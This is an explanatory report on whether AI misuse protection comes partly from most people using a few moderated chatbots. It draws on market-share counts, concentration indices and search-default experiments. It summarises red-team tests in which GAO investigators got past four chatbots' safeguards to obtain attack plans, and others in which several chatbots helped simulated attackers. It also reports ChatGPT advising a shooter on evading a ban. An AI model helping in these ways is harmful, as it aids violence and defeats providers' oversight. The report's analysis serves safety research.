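# How far AI safety depends on most people using a few well-moderated products

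## What does it mean to say that market concentration protects people from AI misuse?

Most people who use artificial intelligence reach it through a few products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The companies behind these products train them to refuse dangerous requests, and they also watch for abuse and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Anyone can download models that refuse almost nothing, but few people seem to look for them. The claim that market concentration protects people is that part of today's protection against AI misuse may come from which products people use, as well as from how each model handles their requests.

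An invented case shows how the protection would work. A man who has just quarrelled with his neighbour asks the chatbot already on his phone how to poison the neighbour's dog. It refuses, and an hour later he has lost interest. He never looks for a model that would have answered, although he could have downloaded one for free. Real cases like this rarely become public, because nothing happens afterwards. Popular chatbots usually refuse to help with explosives or a school shooting, but altered models that answer such requests have become easier to get, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

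The chatbot on the man's phone is a *default product*, one a person gets without choosing because it is preinstalled, preset or the best known. It is probably also a *mass-market product*, one with tens of millions of users or more, whether or not its maker moderates it well. A *safeguard* is anything a provider does to prevent misuse, including refusals, filters, monitoring, bans and reports to the police. The man never looked for an *uncensored model*, one that someone has altered or built so that it rarely refuses.

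### The three premises

The claim rests on three premises:

1. Most harmful attempts begin on a few well-moderated products.
2. Those products stop many of the attempts.
3. Few of the people they stop carry on with a less careful product.

All three have to hold. A chatbot that refuses every harmful request prevents very little misuse if everyone it refuses quickly finds another that will comply.

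The *first-choice share* is the share of harmful attempts that people make first on a well-moderated product. It would be low if most people who intend harm knew in advance that ChatGPT would refuse them and started with an uncensored model. It would also be low if the well-known products were poorly moderated, as some may be. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten leading chatbots with prompts written as if by would-be attackers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped, whereas Meta AI assisted in 97 percent of responses and Perplexity in all of them.

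The *block rate* is the share of harmful attempts that a product stops. It differs from the share of messages that a chatbot refuses, because one attempt can run to many messages. *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2026) describes a test in which investigators at the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks in the spring of 2026. All four platforms applied safeguards, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. The investigators got past them each time, and each platform produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. Scoring only the first replies would have shown some success for the safeguards, but the block rate was zero out of four because it measures the outcome of the whole attempt.

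GAO's investigators, however, had a job to finish, unlike the man with the grudge against a dog. *Casual misuse* is misuse by people who try what is at hand and give up if it takes effort, and *determined misuse* is by people who will search, pay or learn in order to succeed. One product can have a high block rate for casual misuse and a very low one for determined misuse. The GAO test is strong evidence that the second premise fails for determined misuse, but it provides almost no evidence about casual misuse.

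The *displacement rate* is the share of blocked attempts that people then make on a less moderated product. If it were high, most people who were refused would try elsewhere, and the third premise would be false. They could switch to another chatbot they already use instead of an uncensored model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey of chatbot users, found that 82.4 percent of 170 active users had used two or more AI chat products and 52.9 percent had used three or more. Many people who meet a refusal therefore already have another chatbot they can try. If that chatbot is equally strict, the person only meets another safeguard. If it resembles the most compliant products in the attacker tests, the attempt may succeed without the person downloading anything.

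A low displacement rate would still not prove that the refusal had prevented harm, because the person might turn to a search engine, a book or a friend, and the rate doesn't include these. The GAO investigators noted that the information in their attack plans was not new, but the platforms assembled it in hours, when the same work might otherwise have taken weeks or months. Without that time saving, a casual user may give up, but a determined one can still do the work.

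### Hosted models and open-weight models

Several of the safeguards behind the block rate exist only because users reach the model through a company. An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or *weights*, that are set by training. With a hosted model, the file stays on computers that a company controls, and users send questions to those computers and get answers back. With an *open-weight model*, the developer publishes the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it. A company can also host an open-weight model and add safeguards, but its users can still download the file and run it without the host.

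Open-weight and closed models can both be trained to refuse harmful requests, but safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) contains the same judgement and adds that the risks spread across borders irreversibly once the weights are public.

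A company can monitor how people use an AI model only if it hosts the model. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend, and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI detected the danger signs, reviewed the conversations and reported him to the FBI, as Park Ji-eun (2026) wrote for the South Korean outlet iNews24. Police arrested him, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. If he had typed the same messages into a model running on his own laptop, no company could have read them.

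Bans also require a host, but they are weaker than they look because a determined person can open a new account. The person who carried out the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 had already lost a ChatGPT account and kept using the product. ChatGPT reportedly gave the shooter advice on avoiding another ban (MobileSyrup, *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026).

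The provider of a hosted model can also correct a mistake after release by withdrawing or repairing the model for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and no one can recall the copies already in circulation. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that many existing safety procedures assume a developer who can gate access, monitor use and roll back a release, none of which the developer can do after an open release. Their account carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open models itself. They also note that a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release.

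Misusing open-weight models still takes some effort. The largest need substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Sites that distribute models can also take down harmful ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such removals a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but warns that motivated people can find copies elsewhere. Removals work by making models harder to find, much as the man in the example was protected because he never searched.

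### Why a share of users is not a share of attempts

The first-choice share cannot be read directly from market data. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together held about 84 percent of the market in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower figures in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution*, but the share of harmful attempts that begin on those three products could be different.

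People who intend harm may choose different AI products from everyone else. Suppose that, of 100 people, 90 use a careful chatbot and ten use an uncensored model. If each of the 90 makes one harmful attempt a year and each of the ten makes nine, both groups make 90 attempts, so the careful chatbot has 90 percent of the users but only half of the attempts. Its share of attempts could instead exceed its share of users if most people who run uncensored models want privacy or are tired of chatbots refusing innocent questions.

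Market data is also harder to interpret when people use several products. Someone may draft work emails in ChatGPT and use another product for requests that ChatGPT would refuse. Market data would correctly count that person as a ChatGPT user but would not show where the harmful request went. Counts of visits and app users also miss models that people run on their own computers, since these need no internet connection. This gap is serious because whether market concentration protects people depends on how these models are used.

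Attempts also differ enormously in how much harm they could do. If a thousand people ask moderated products for help with a cruel prank and one person planning a bombing goes to an uncensored model, the first-choice share is 99.9 percent. The protection could therefore cover most attempts but little of the potential harm, so any estimate has to specify the kind of misuse it covers.

### Two claims that sound similar

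The three premises concern the share of misuse attempts that encounter good safeguards, and the number of companies matters only insofar as it affects that share. Five careful companies would protect people as well as one careful company, and a single dominant company with poor safeguards would be worse than either. The premises therefore don't make monopoly a good thing. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also lists market concentration among the risks of AI, because a fault in one widely used model could disrupt finance, healthcare and other critical sectors at the same time.

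In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek wrote that fierce competition may push developers to skimp on safety research, and that a few developers are easier to monitor than many. But they also wrote that companies with monopoly profits can build more powerful models faster and have more money to influence regulation in their favour. They wanted governments to keep the market open to challengers and to hold the companies in it to high safety standards, roughly as governments regulate public utilities. Someone could accept all three premises as a description of the present and still support that policy, or a break-up of the largest firms.

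The claim also doesn't imply that governments should ban open-weight models. It concerns how many people use uncensored models to do harm, given that such models already exist. A ban would also sacrifice the benefits of open models. Tse and colleagues list independent scrutiny, safety research, private use on a person's own machine and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect. Specialists use the term *marginal risk* for the danger a new release adds beyond that of models already available. Even a model with a high marginal risk may do little harm while almost nobody uses it, but much more once it is built into a popular app.

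### A layer that nobody designed

Safety engineers use the term "defence in depth" for having several independent safeguards, so that one can fail without disaster. People's habit of staying with familiar products would be one more safeguard. It is reasonable to call it hidden, because any protection it provides is a by-product of companies pursuing users for commercial reasons.

Tests of single models do not measure the protection from market concentration either. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and GAO both had testers use a given product. Their results show how the product responds to a request, but not how many people with the same intention would have used that product, or what they would have done after a refusal. An uncensored model gets the same score whether a hundred people use it or a hundred million, so the protection could weaken while every model's score stayed the same.

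No single author appears to have set out all three premises together, although parts of the argument are old. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, liable for misconduct that they did not commit but might have prevented. An AI provider is in a similar position when its users misuse its product. Such a gatekeeper is useful only while wrongdoers cannot easily turn to a more permissive one, and market concentration leaves them fewer alternatives.

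In May 2019, when critics were calling for Facebook to be broken up, its head, Mark Zuckerberg, linked safety to company size. He told reporters that Facebook's safety budget was larger than Twitter's entire revenue that year (Euronews, 2019). Fortune (2019), which was evidently sceptical of his motives, reported him as suggesting that smaller companies carved out of Facebook would spend less on policing their services. Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and his argument covers only the block rate, since it concerns what a large company can afford and leaves out where its banned users go. A commentary from NYU Stern, New York University's business school, made the more modest point that a break-up would not deal with disinformation and harmful content.

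Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) made an early case for keeping AI models behind a provider's controls. It covers the reasoning about hosts but not the part about people's habits. A short post by the security writer Miessler, *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?* (2026), comes closest to the whole argument. He observes that handguns are available all over the world, yet grocery stores do not stock them beside the snacks, because a little friction keeps some people from acting on impulse. He accepts that models willing to help with violence will exist, but objects to their becoming the norm for billions of people. He also supports open models and wants them to match or beat the closed ones. Miessler calls his view common sense and gives no figures for how many people the friction stops.

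## How concentrated is the use of AI?

Market researchers count users, app activity and website visits, which are the nearest available substitutes for the first-choice share. By all of these counts, ChatGPT is the largest AI assistant, and two or three products account for most use. The size of ChatGPT's lead varies between counts, and the figures for some of the smaller products vary even more.

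### Four counts of the same market

ChatGPT's market share fell below half for the first time in March 2026, using the definition in Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), which is a product's share of unique users across mobile apps and the web. ChatGPT still had more than 1.1 billion monthly users in May, compared with 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

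Apptopia, another research company, tracks only mobile apps. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) reports Apptopia's market shares for January 2026, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, ranked third.

Every month, the marketing agency Momentic compiles Similarweb's estimates of website visits. Its *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) covers 10.68 billion visits to seven assistants in October. A fourth count, by the marketing firm Graphite, adds app sessions to web visits and gives ChatGPT by far the widest lead, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

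| What the count covers | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, apps and web (Sensor Tower, in Tech Newsday) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | under 5% |
| App use (Apptopia, in Blacker) | January 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | not given | 15.2% |
| Visits to seven websites (Similarweb, in Momentic) | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 1.9% |
| Web and app sessions, six assistants (Graphite, in EconoTimes) | September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | under 10% |

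Sensor Tower's count comes closest to what the first premise needs, because it counts people and includes both apps and websites.

### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of Grok's share differ widely. In January 2026 it had 15.2 percent of Apptopia's app market but 3.5 percent of Similarweb's web visits, so a difference in dates does not explain the gap. Grok's users also do not seem unusually likely to use its app. In the United States in May 2026, apps accounted for 39 percent of Grok's users and 38 percent of ChatGPT's, according to the Similarweb data in Momentic. Apptopia's figure is a share of daily users, which gives more weight to products that people open often, but so does a count of visits. Some people also use Grok inside the social network X, and they are not included in visits to Grok's own website. Much of the gap remains unexplained. The gap matters because Grok's image generator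 had weak safeguards in early 2026, and a product with 15 percent of the market exposes far more people than one with 2 percent.

Surveys give yet another ranking. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 8 percent of US adults in February 2026 said they ever used Grok and 6 percent said they ever used Claude. But Claude had more than five times as many US web visits as Grok in October. Claude grew quickly between the two dates, but the survey also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses it all day.

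Graphite and Momentic both use Similarweb data, but for September 2026 Graphite put ChatGPT's share of AI use at more than 81 percent and Momentic put it at 57.4 percent. The main difference is that Graphite includes mobile apps, which carry 83 percent of AI use worldwide according to its report, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*. However, Graphite adds app sessions to web visits, which are measured differently. A web visit lasts until the user has been inactive for 30 minutes, while an app session covers only the time the app is in use. Someone who opens ChatGPT four times in half an hour could therefore add four sessions on a phone but only one visit on a laptop. *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* also discloses that its author, who runs Graphite, has a financial interest in arguing that AI is large and growing.

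Statcounter's figures are the least useful for measuring how concentrated AI use is, although news outlets often quote them. Statcounter appears to count the visitors that chatbots send to other websites, so a chatbot that supplies many links gets a high share even if few people use it. *Chatbots IA, le baromètre de septembre* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's Statcounter share was 80.48 percent in September 2026. In October it was 51.58 percent, even though ChatGPT's web visits rose by 2 percent between those months.

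### Calculating the concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each product's percentage share and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten products of equal size score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring makes the largest products account for most of the total.

For January 2025, Blacker gives ChatGPT 69.1 percent of the app market and Gemini 14.7 percent:

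- ChatGPT: 69.1² ≈ 4,775
- Gemini: 14.7² ≈ 216
- Total for the two: about 4,990

Other apps held the remaining 16.2 percent. If a single app had held all of it, that would have added about 262 (16.2²) to the HHI, so the true HHI was between about 4,990 and 5,250.

For January 2026 there are three known shares:

- ChatGPT: 45.3² ≈ 2,052
- Gemini: 25.2² ≈ 635
- Grok: 15.2² ≈ 231
- Total for the three: about 2,920

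The remaining 14.3 percent could add at most 204 points, bringing the HHI to no more than about 3,120, roughly 2,000 points lower than a year earlier. Blacker describes Grok's share as a share of daily users but doesn't say whether the other shares are too, which weakens the calculation. Without Grok, the two leaders alone would still give an HHI of nearly 2,690.

Under the 2023 merger guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, a market counts as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. The threshold in the previous guidelines, from 2010, was 2,500. The chatbot market's HHI was above both thresholds even after its steep fall.

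### Where ChatGPT's lost share went

A falling HHI sounds like bad news for the protection that concentration may provide. But people who move from one careful product to another are no less protected. Similarweb's shares for the seven assistants, as Momentic gives them, make it possible to follow both the HHI and the combined share of the three largest products:

| Month | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together | HHI |
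|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 79.0% | 88.0% | 6,352 |
| October 2025 | 73.1% | 89.4% | 5,577 |
| April 2026 | 54.7% | 90.3% | 3,839 |
| October 2026 | 56.6% | 93.0% | 3,968 |

ChatGPT's share fell by more than 22 percentage points in 17 months, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, fell by over a third. Over the same period, the combined share of the three largest products rose by five points. The HHI stopped falling in the spring of 2026 and has since risen slightly.

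ChatGPT's market share fell 23 points between June 2025 and May 2026, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). Gemini took most of that share, while Claude's growth accounted for about seven points. ChatGPT's visits stayed roughly flat as the market grew, so its falling share does not mean that users were leaving in large numbers.

Some Americans do seem to have left ChatGPT after OpenAI made an agreement with the US defence department. The rate of US uninstalls peaked in March 2026 at roughly 200 percent above its average. Huang (2026) reported in *State of AI 2026* that many of these users appear to have switched to Claude, whose maker had declined a similar partnership. They moved quickly, but to another mass-market product with safeguards.

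Apptopia's app data, reported in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026), is less reassuring. Between January 2025 and January 2026, ChatGPT's market share fell by 23.8 percentage points, while Gemini's rose by 10.5 and Grok's by 13.6, from 1.6 to 15.2 percent. The combined share of ChatGPT and Gemini fell from 83.8 to 70.5 percent. If these figures are right, and Grok does not count as well moderated, the well-moderated share of the app market may have shrunk considerably in one year. Grok's web visits have since dropped from a peak of 326 million in March 2026 to 204 million in October, which suggests that its rise did not last.

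The 93 percent is also a share of use among only seven large assistants, so it would not change if use of uncensored chatbots outside that group grew rapidly. It counts use of three products that have safeguards, whether or not those safeguards work.

### People who use several assistants

Market shares also don't show how many people could switch products without installing anything. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore 2026), a ranking from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that about 20 percent of the people who use ChatGPT's website in a given week also use Gemini that week. Blacker also found that about 20 percent of AI users used at least two apps.

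The overlap is much larger over longer periods. Pew Research Center asked US adults whether they ever use each of seven chatbots, and the shares who said yes add up to 116 percent. Tech Newsday reported from Pew's research that nearly half of US adults use chatbots at all, so the average user must have used more than two of the seven. Most active users in the small *Beyond Benchmarks* survey had also used at least two products. Most users seem to rely on one assistant in an ordinary week but know how to use another.

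The longer period is probably more relevant to the displacement rate, because a person who has just been refused only needs to remember the other chatbot. That chatbot is usually another large product with safeguards, although 14 percent of adults in the Pew survey used Meta AI, one of the most compliant chatbots in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test.

### China, Russia and the rest of the world

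In 16 of the 18 countries outside the United States for which Momentic gives figures, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together received more than 93 percent of visits to the seven assistants in September 2026. The combined share hardly varied between countries, although Gemini narrowly led ChatGPT in Italy and the two were close in Vietnam and Turkey.

The exceptions are Russia, where the three products had about 62 percent of visits, and China, where they had about 25 percent. The Chinese assistant DeepSeek received 32 percent of visits in Russia and 73 percent in China. These figures overstate the Western products' share because the seven assistants exclude local ones such as Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, which is larger in China than any of the seven. In Russia, according to Moore, 71 million people a month use a browser from the company Yandex that has a built-in assistant. She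 describes separate Western, Chinese and Russian ecosystems, and attributes the split to Western sanctions on Russia and to Chinese rules that require AI providers to register, store data in the country and comply with censorship.

Chinese users therefore also reach AI mainly through companies that filter its output. But a filter for political speech may not block a request for help with a poison, so heavy use of a few censored products is not evidence of protection against misuse. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, so visits to its website show only part of their use.

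### What the counts leave out

All of these counts leave out models that people run on their own computers and much of the AI built into other products. According to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, Google's AI search summaries reach more than two billion people a month, which is more than any standalone assistant. People use Meta AI inside apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram, and most use of Microsoft's Copilot is in Windows and Office. Counting the AI inside other products would lower ChatGPT's share, but it would probably raise the share of AI use that goes through very large companies, since they own most of these apps.

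AI use through other companies' products is harder to measure. A small company can build a chatbot by sending its customers' messages to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic through an API, which lets one program communicate with another. The customer visits the small company's website, and the safeguards come partly from that company and partly from the model's maker. Web-traffic data misses this kind of use, as the World Bank notes, along with AI that businesses deploy internally. A survey by Menlo Ventures, which Nolan cites, gave Anthropic about a third of the business market, OpenAI 25 percent and Google about 20 percent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, but its figures suggest that the same three companies lead among businesses, in a different order.

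OpenRouter, a service through which people send requests to any of more than 300 models, offers a rare view of developer traffic. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) of this traffic. They could not read the conversations, so they used records of which model handled each request and how much text it involved. Closed models handled about 70 percent of the tokens on average over the year to November 2025, but the share of open-weight models grew steadily to about a third by the end of that period. Much of that growth came from Chinese models, whose weekly share rose from a low of 1.2 percent to a peak of nearly 30 percent.

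About half of the open-weight traffic, or roughly a sixth of all the text on OpenRouter, was roleplay, which includes storytelling, games and conversations with invented characters. The estimate comes from software that sorted a random sample of about 0.25 percent of requests by topic. Closed models' share of roleplay fell from around 70 percent in May 2025 to 42 percent by late 2025. Most roleplay is presumably harmless, and price may explain part of the change. Even so, people on OpenRouter evidently choose different models for different purposes, and they favour open-weight models where the content rules of closed ones are most likely to restrict them. If people with harmful intentions choose in the same way, market share will overstate the first-choice share.

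OpenRouter is unlikely to be representative of how the general public uses AI, although Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, describe it that way. Its users select a model for each request, whereas most people use whatever their chatbot provides. It has millions of users, while ChatGPT has more than 1.1 billion. Tokens also measure text rather than people, so one programmer whose software reads thousands of pages of code can outweigh many casual users. Open-weight models are not necessarily uncensored, and on OpenRouter they still have a host. The one-third of traffic that went to open-weight models is therefore not an estimate of how many people use AI without safeguards.

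## Why do people stay with the product put in front of them?

Many people keep using the first search engine or chatbot they meet, even when a rival is a few clicks away. This habit could strengthen the protection that market concentration provides in two ways. If people turn to a default product without thinking, the first-choice share will be high, and if they also stay with it after a refusal, the displacement rate will be low. The best evidence of this habit comes from web search, where Google has about 90 percent of the world market and pays phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default.

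### An experiment with Google and Bing

The most detailed study is a field experiment that Allcott, Castillo and colleagues describe in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). In March and April 2024 they recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. 2,354 desktop and laptop users installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The results cover the 1,461 who met the study's other conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96 percent of them mainly used Google before the experiment, and the rest Microsoft's Bing.

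The economists randomly assigned the Google users to a small control group or to one of three treatments:

- Active Choice (149 people): participants had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then received instructions for setting it.
- Default Change (136 people): participants could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody reminded them to change back.
- Switch Bonus (1,059 people): participants could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, after which they had to choose a default.

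Having to choose a search engine made almost no difference. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users in the Active Choice group, about two people, switched to Bing. Most people who use Google evidently want it, or at least think they do.

A temporary change of default had a much longer effect. In the Default Change group, 81 percent accepted the $10. Among those who accepted and complied, Bing's share of searches was 66 percent after one week, 60 percent after two weeks and still 46 percent after two months, although they could have returned to Google on the third day. When asked why they were still using Bing, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38 percent said they preferred Bing. Across the whole group, including people who turned down the offer, Bing's share settled at about 40 percent.

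In the Switch Bonus group, 33 percent of those who had switched to Bing for the money kept it when they had to choose at the end of the two weeks. Two-thirds of those who kept it and answered a survey said Bing was better than they had expected. People who accept money to use Bing may already like it more, so comparing whole groups is fairer. By the end of the experiment, Bing had 22 percent of searches in the Switch Bonus group, including people who declined the offer, and 2.5 percent in the Active Choice group. Both groups made a deliberate choice, but many people in the Switch Bonus group had used Bing for two weeks first.

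### Three reasons for staying

Allcott and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to these results in order to separate three reasons why people stay with a default.

The switching cost, meaning the time and trouble of changing a setting, was negligible, at about 0.4 cents per two weeks. Inattention mattered far more. The economists estimate that 34 percent of users never reconsider their search engine (95 percent confidence interval, 20 to 41 percent).

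The remaining reason is unfamiliarity. People who had never used Bing expected it to be worse than they later found it. Before trying Bing, the median user of Google's Chrome browser would have needed $3.20 to use it for two weeks. Afterwards, they would have needed $2.99. This small change altered many people's choice because they were close to indifferent. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31 percent. Others cared a great deal, and even an offer of $25 raised Bing's share to only 74 percent.

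The effect of inattention depends on which product is the default. Suppose that all Chrome users had tried both search engines. On the economists' estimates, 18 percent would then pick Bing if they thought about it. Leaving out the tiny switching cost, Bing's share would be:

- with Google as the default: 0.66 × 18% ≈ 12%, because only the 66 percent who ever pay attention act on their preference
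- with Bing as the default: 34% + (0.66 × 18%) ≈ 46%, because the 34 percent who never reconsider also stay with Bing

People have the same preferences in both cases, so inattention accounts for the whole 34-percentage-point difference. Inattention would keep people using a chatbot with poor safeguards just as much as one with good safeguards.

The economists also used their model to simulate how various changes would affect Google's share of desktop search in the United States:

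| Simulated change | Google's share |
|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine at installation | 87.6% |
| Everyone knows how good both search engines are | 79.7% |
| No switching costs, inattention or misperceptions | 75.8% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users must choose | 74.1% |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% |

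Google would keep three-quarters of the market even if all three reasons for staying disappeared, because most people prefer it. Forcing Bing on everyone would split the market evenly between the two companies, but would leave each user about $73 a year worse off. If people also stay with ChatGPT or Gemini mainly because they prefer them, removing the advantages of default placement would not spread their users across dozens of small products.

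The tiny switching cost raises the question of why Google pays so much for default placement, including about $20 billion to Apple in 2021. Allcott and colleagues' answer is that the payments stop people from ever trying a rival. Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, offers a different explanation. A search engine learns from its users, so a default that brings in a few more people also improves the results, which attracts still more people. In his model, winning the default raises a company's market share by

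σ ÷ 2(t − η)

where σ is the switching cost, t is the strength of people's personal tastes for one search engine or the other, and η is how much a search engine improves with use. If σ is 0.04 and t is 1, the default is worth 2 percentage points when there is no learning (η = 0) and 10 points when learning is strong (η = 0.8). However, Allcott and colleagues estimate that all of Google's data would raise the rate at which people click Bing's top result only from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. They call this part of their work speculative, but it suggests that learning is too weak for Hovenkamp's mechanism to explain much in search.

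The experiment covered only desktop and laptop computers, and changing a default may be harder on a phone. The participants were younger, better educated and better paid than the average American, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to change a habit for $10. The Default Change group was also small. Three of the five economists used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has been a litigation consultant for Google.

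The study's choice of participants matters even more when its results are applied to chatbots. It kept only people with one clear main search engine, and its Google users made 98 percent of their searches on Google. Chatbot users are less likely to stick to one product, so unfamiliarity probably does less to stop people switching between ChatGPT and Gemini than between Google and Bing.

### Choice screens in Europe, Russia and Turkey

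Several governments have tried to reduce Google's dominance in search by changing defaults on Android phones. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) estimates that Google lost less than one percentage point of market share in the European Economic Area, but more than 10 points in Russia and Turkey.

The European and Russian measures reached different users. In Europe, people saw a list of search engines only when they set up a new Android device. Decarolis and colleagues explained in a 2023 working paper that all Android users in Russia could choose between Google, Yandex and Mail.ru. The Russian list also included a strong local competitor, Yandex. The economists found that search engines gained more from a choice screen where people already knew them.

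Turkey's competition authority made Google change its contracts so that phone makers, rather than users, could choose a different default search engine. In May 2020 Yandex announced that it had become the default on phones from Huawei, one of the largest manufacturers. A single business deal could thus switch a large group of people to another search engine without any decision on their part.

The small European effect agrees with the Active Choice result, although one comes from national market data and the other from an experiment with individuals. Improving the European screen did not seem to help much either. Google at first auctioned places on it, then from September 2021 gave them free to the five most popular search engines. Decarolis and colleagues found that this change had no significant effect on Google's share, even though its largest competitor now appeared more often. People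 who already have a product they like rarely leave it when shown a list of unfamiliar names. Makers of uncensored models, which few people know by name, would presumably gain little from appearing on such a list.

### How AI assistants become defaults

Large technology companies can put an AI assistant in front of people who never looked for one. According to EMARKETER, Google has built Gemini into Search, Gmail, Chrome and Android, and Microsoft has built Copilot into Windows, its office software and the Edge browser. Meta AI appears in Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, and Grok in X. In mid-2026, Apple was preparing a new version of Siri that would work inside the camera, messaging and calendar apps on its devices.

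EMARKETER treats these built-in assistants as a main reason for ChatGPT's falling market share. Gemini's growth fits that explanation, but Claude's does not, because Anthropic has no phone operating system or social network to distribute it through. ChatGPT grew to more than a billion users without either. People default to it mainly because it is the best known, so a law on preinstalled apps would barely affect its position.

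People are probably less likely to stay with a preset assistant than with a preset search engine. Searches that a person types into a browser's address bar go to the default search engine. A phone's built-in assistant receives only the requests that the person makes through its button or voice command, and the person can open the ChatGPT app from the same screen. Someone might set timers with one assistant and write letters with the other. But a chatbot that remembers a user's earlier conversations may be harder to leave than a search engine.

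Evidence of inertia among chatbot users is mixed and less direct. ChatGPT's steady web visits suggest that most of its users stayed, but visits could also have held steady if new users replaced many who left. EMARKETER compares movement between assistants to the video streaming market but does not report how many people switch.

The clearest wave of switching was the jump in ChatGPT uninstalls after OpenAI's defence agreement. News of the agreement may have made some users think about a product they normally used out of habit, as the economists did with the Active Choice group. Unlike Google's users, many of them then left. They had a reason to object to ChatGPT, and Claude was a well-known alternative.

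### What courts and regulators have changed

Measures against Google's search monopoly now also cover AI assistants. In August 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. According to the US Department of Justice, the remedies Judge Amit Mehta ordered in September 2025 forbid exclusive distribution contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google must also let phone makers and browser companies offer other companies' AI products alongside Google's.

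Mehta's final judgment, in December 2025, added that Google must renegotiate every year any contract that makes its search engine or AI app the default. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) notes that this gives AI companies in particular a regular chance to compete for the position. But Mehta did not ban Google's payments for default placement, which come to more than $26 billion a year, as PBS's *Judge orders search shakeup in Google monopoly case* reported. Google can still pay Apple for a place on the iPhone, as long as the contract is not exclusive.

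The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but Google had not yet had to share any search data by late May. A technical committee still had to settle the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and which companies would qualify, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026). Allcott and colleagues expect data sharing to have almost no effect on market shares, which suggests that the delay makes little difference to those shares.

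Google has appealed the finding that it broke the law, and the government has cross-appealed to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and other partners, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument by 21 October, the date of the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides had asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

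The European Union has gone further on access to phones. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open Android to rival assistants under the Digital Markets Act, a law that restricts how the largest technology companies treat competitors. Users will be able to call up their preferred assistant by voice and have it carry out tasks in other apps, as Siddiqui reported in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (2026). Google has until July 2027 to make the changes, according to Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*. Android runs on about 60 percent of EU smartphones, so the decision could affect a large share of Europeans.

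Google objects that giving outside apps such deep access to a phone would bypass its protections and could cause a security disaster. Google has a commercial interest in saying so, but an assistant that can send messages and operate other apps could do more damage than one that only answers questions, so the quality of its safeguards matters more.

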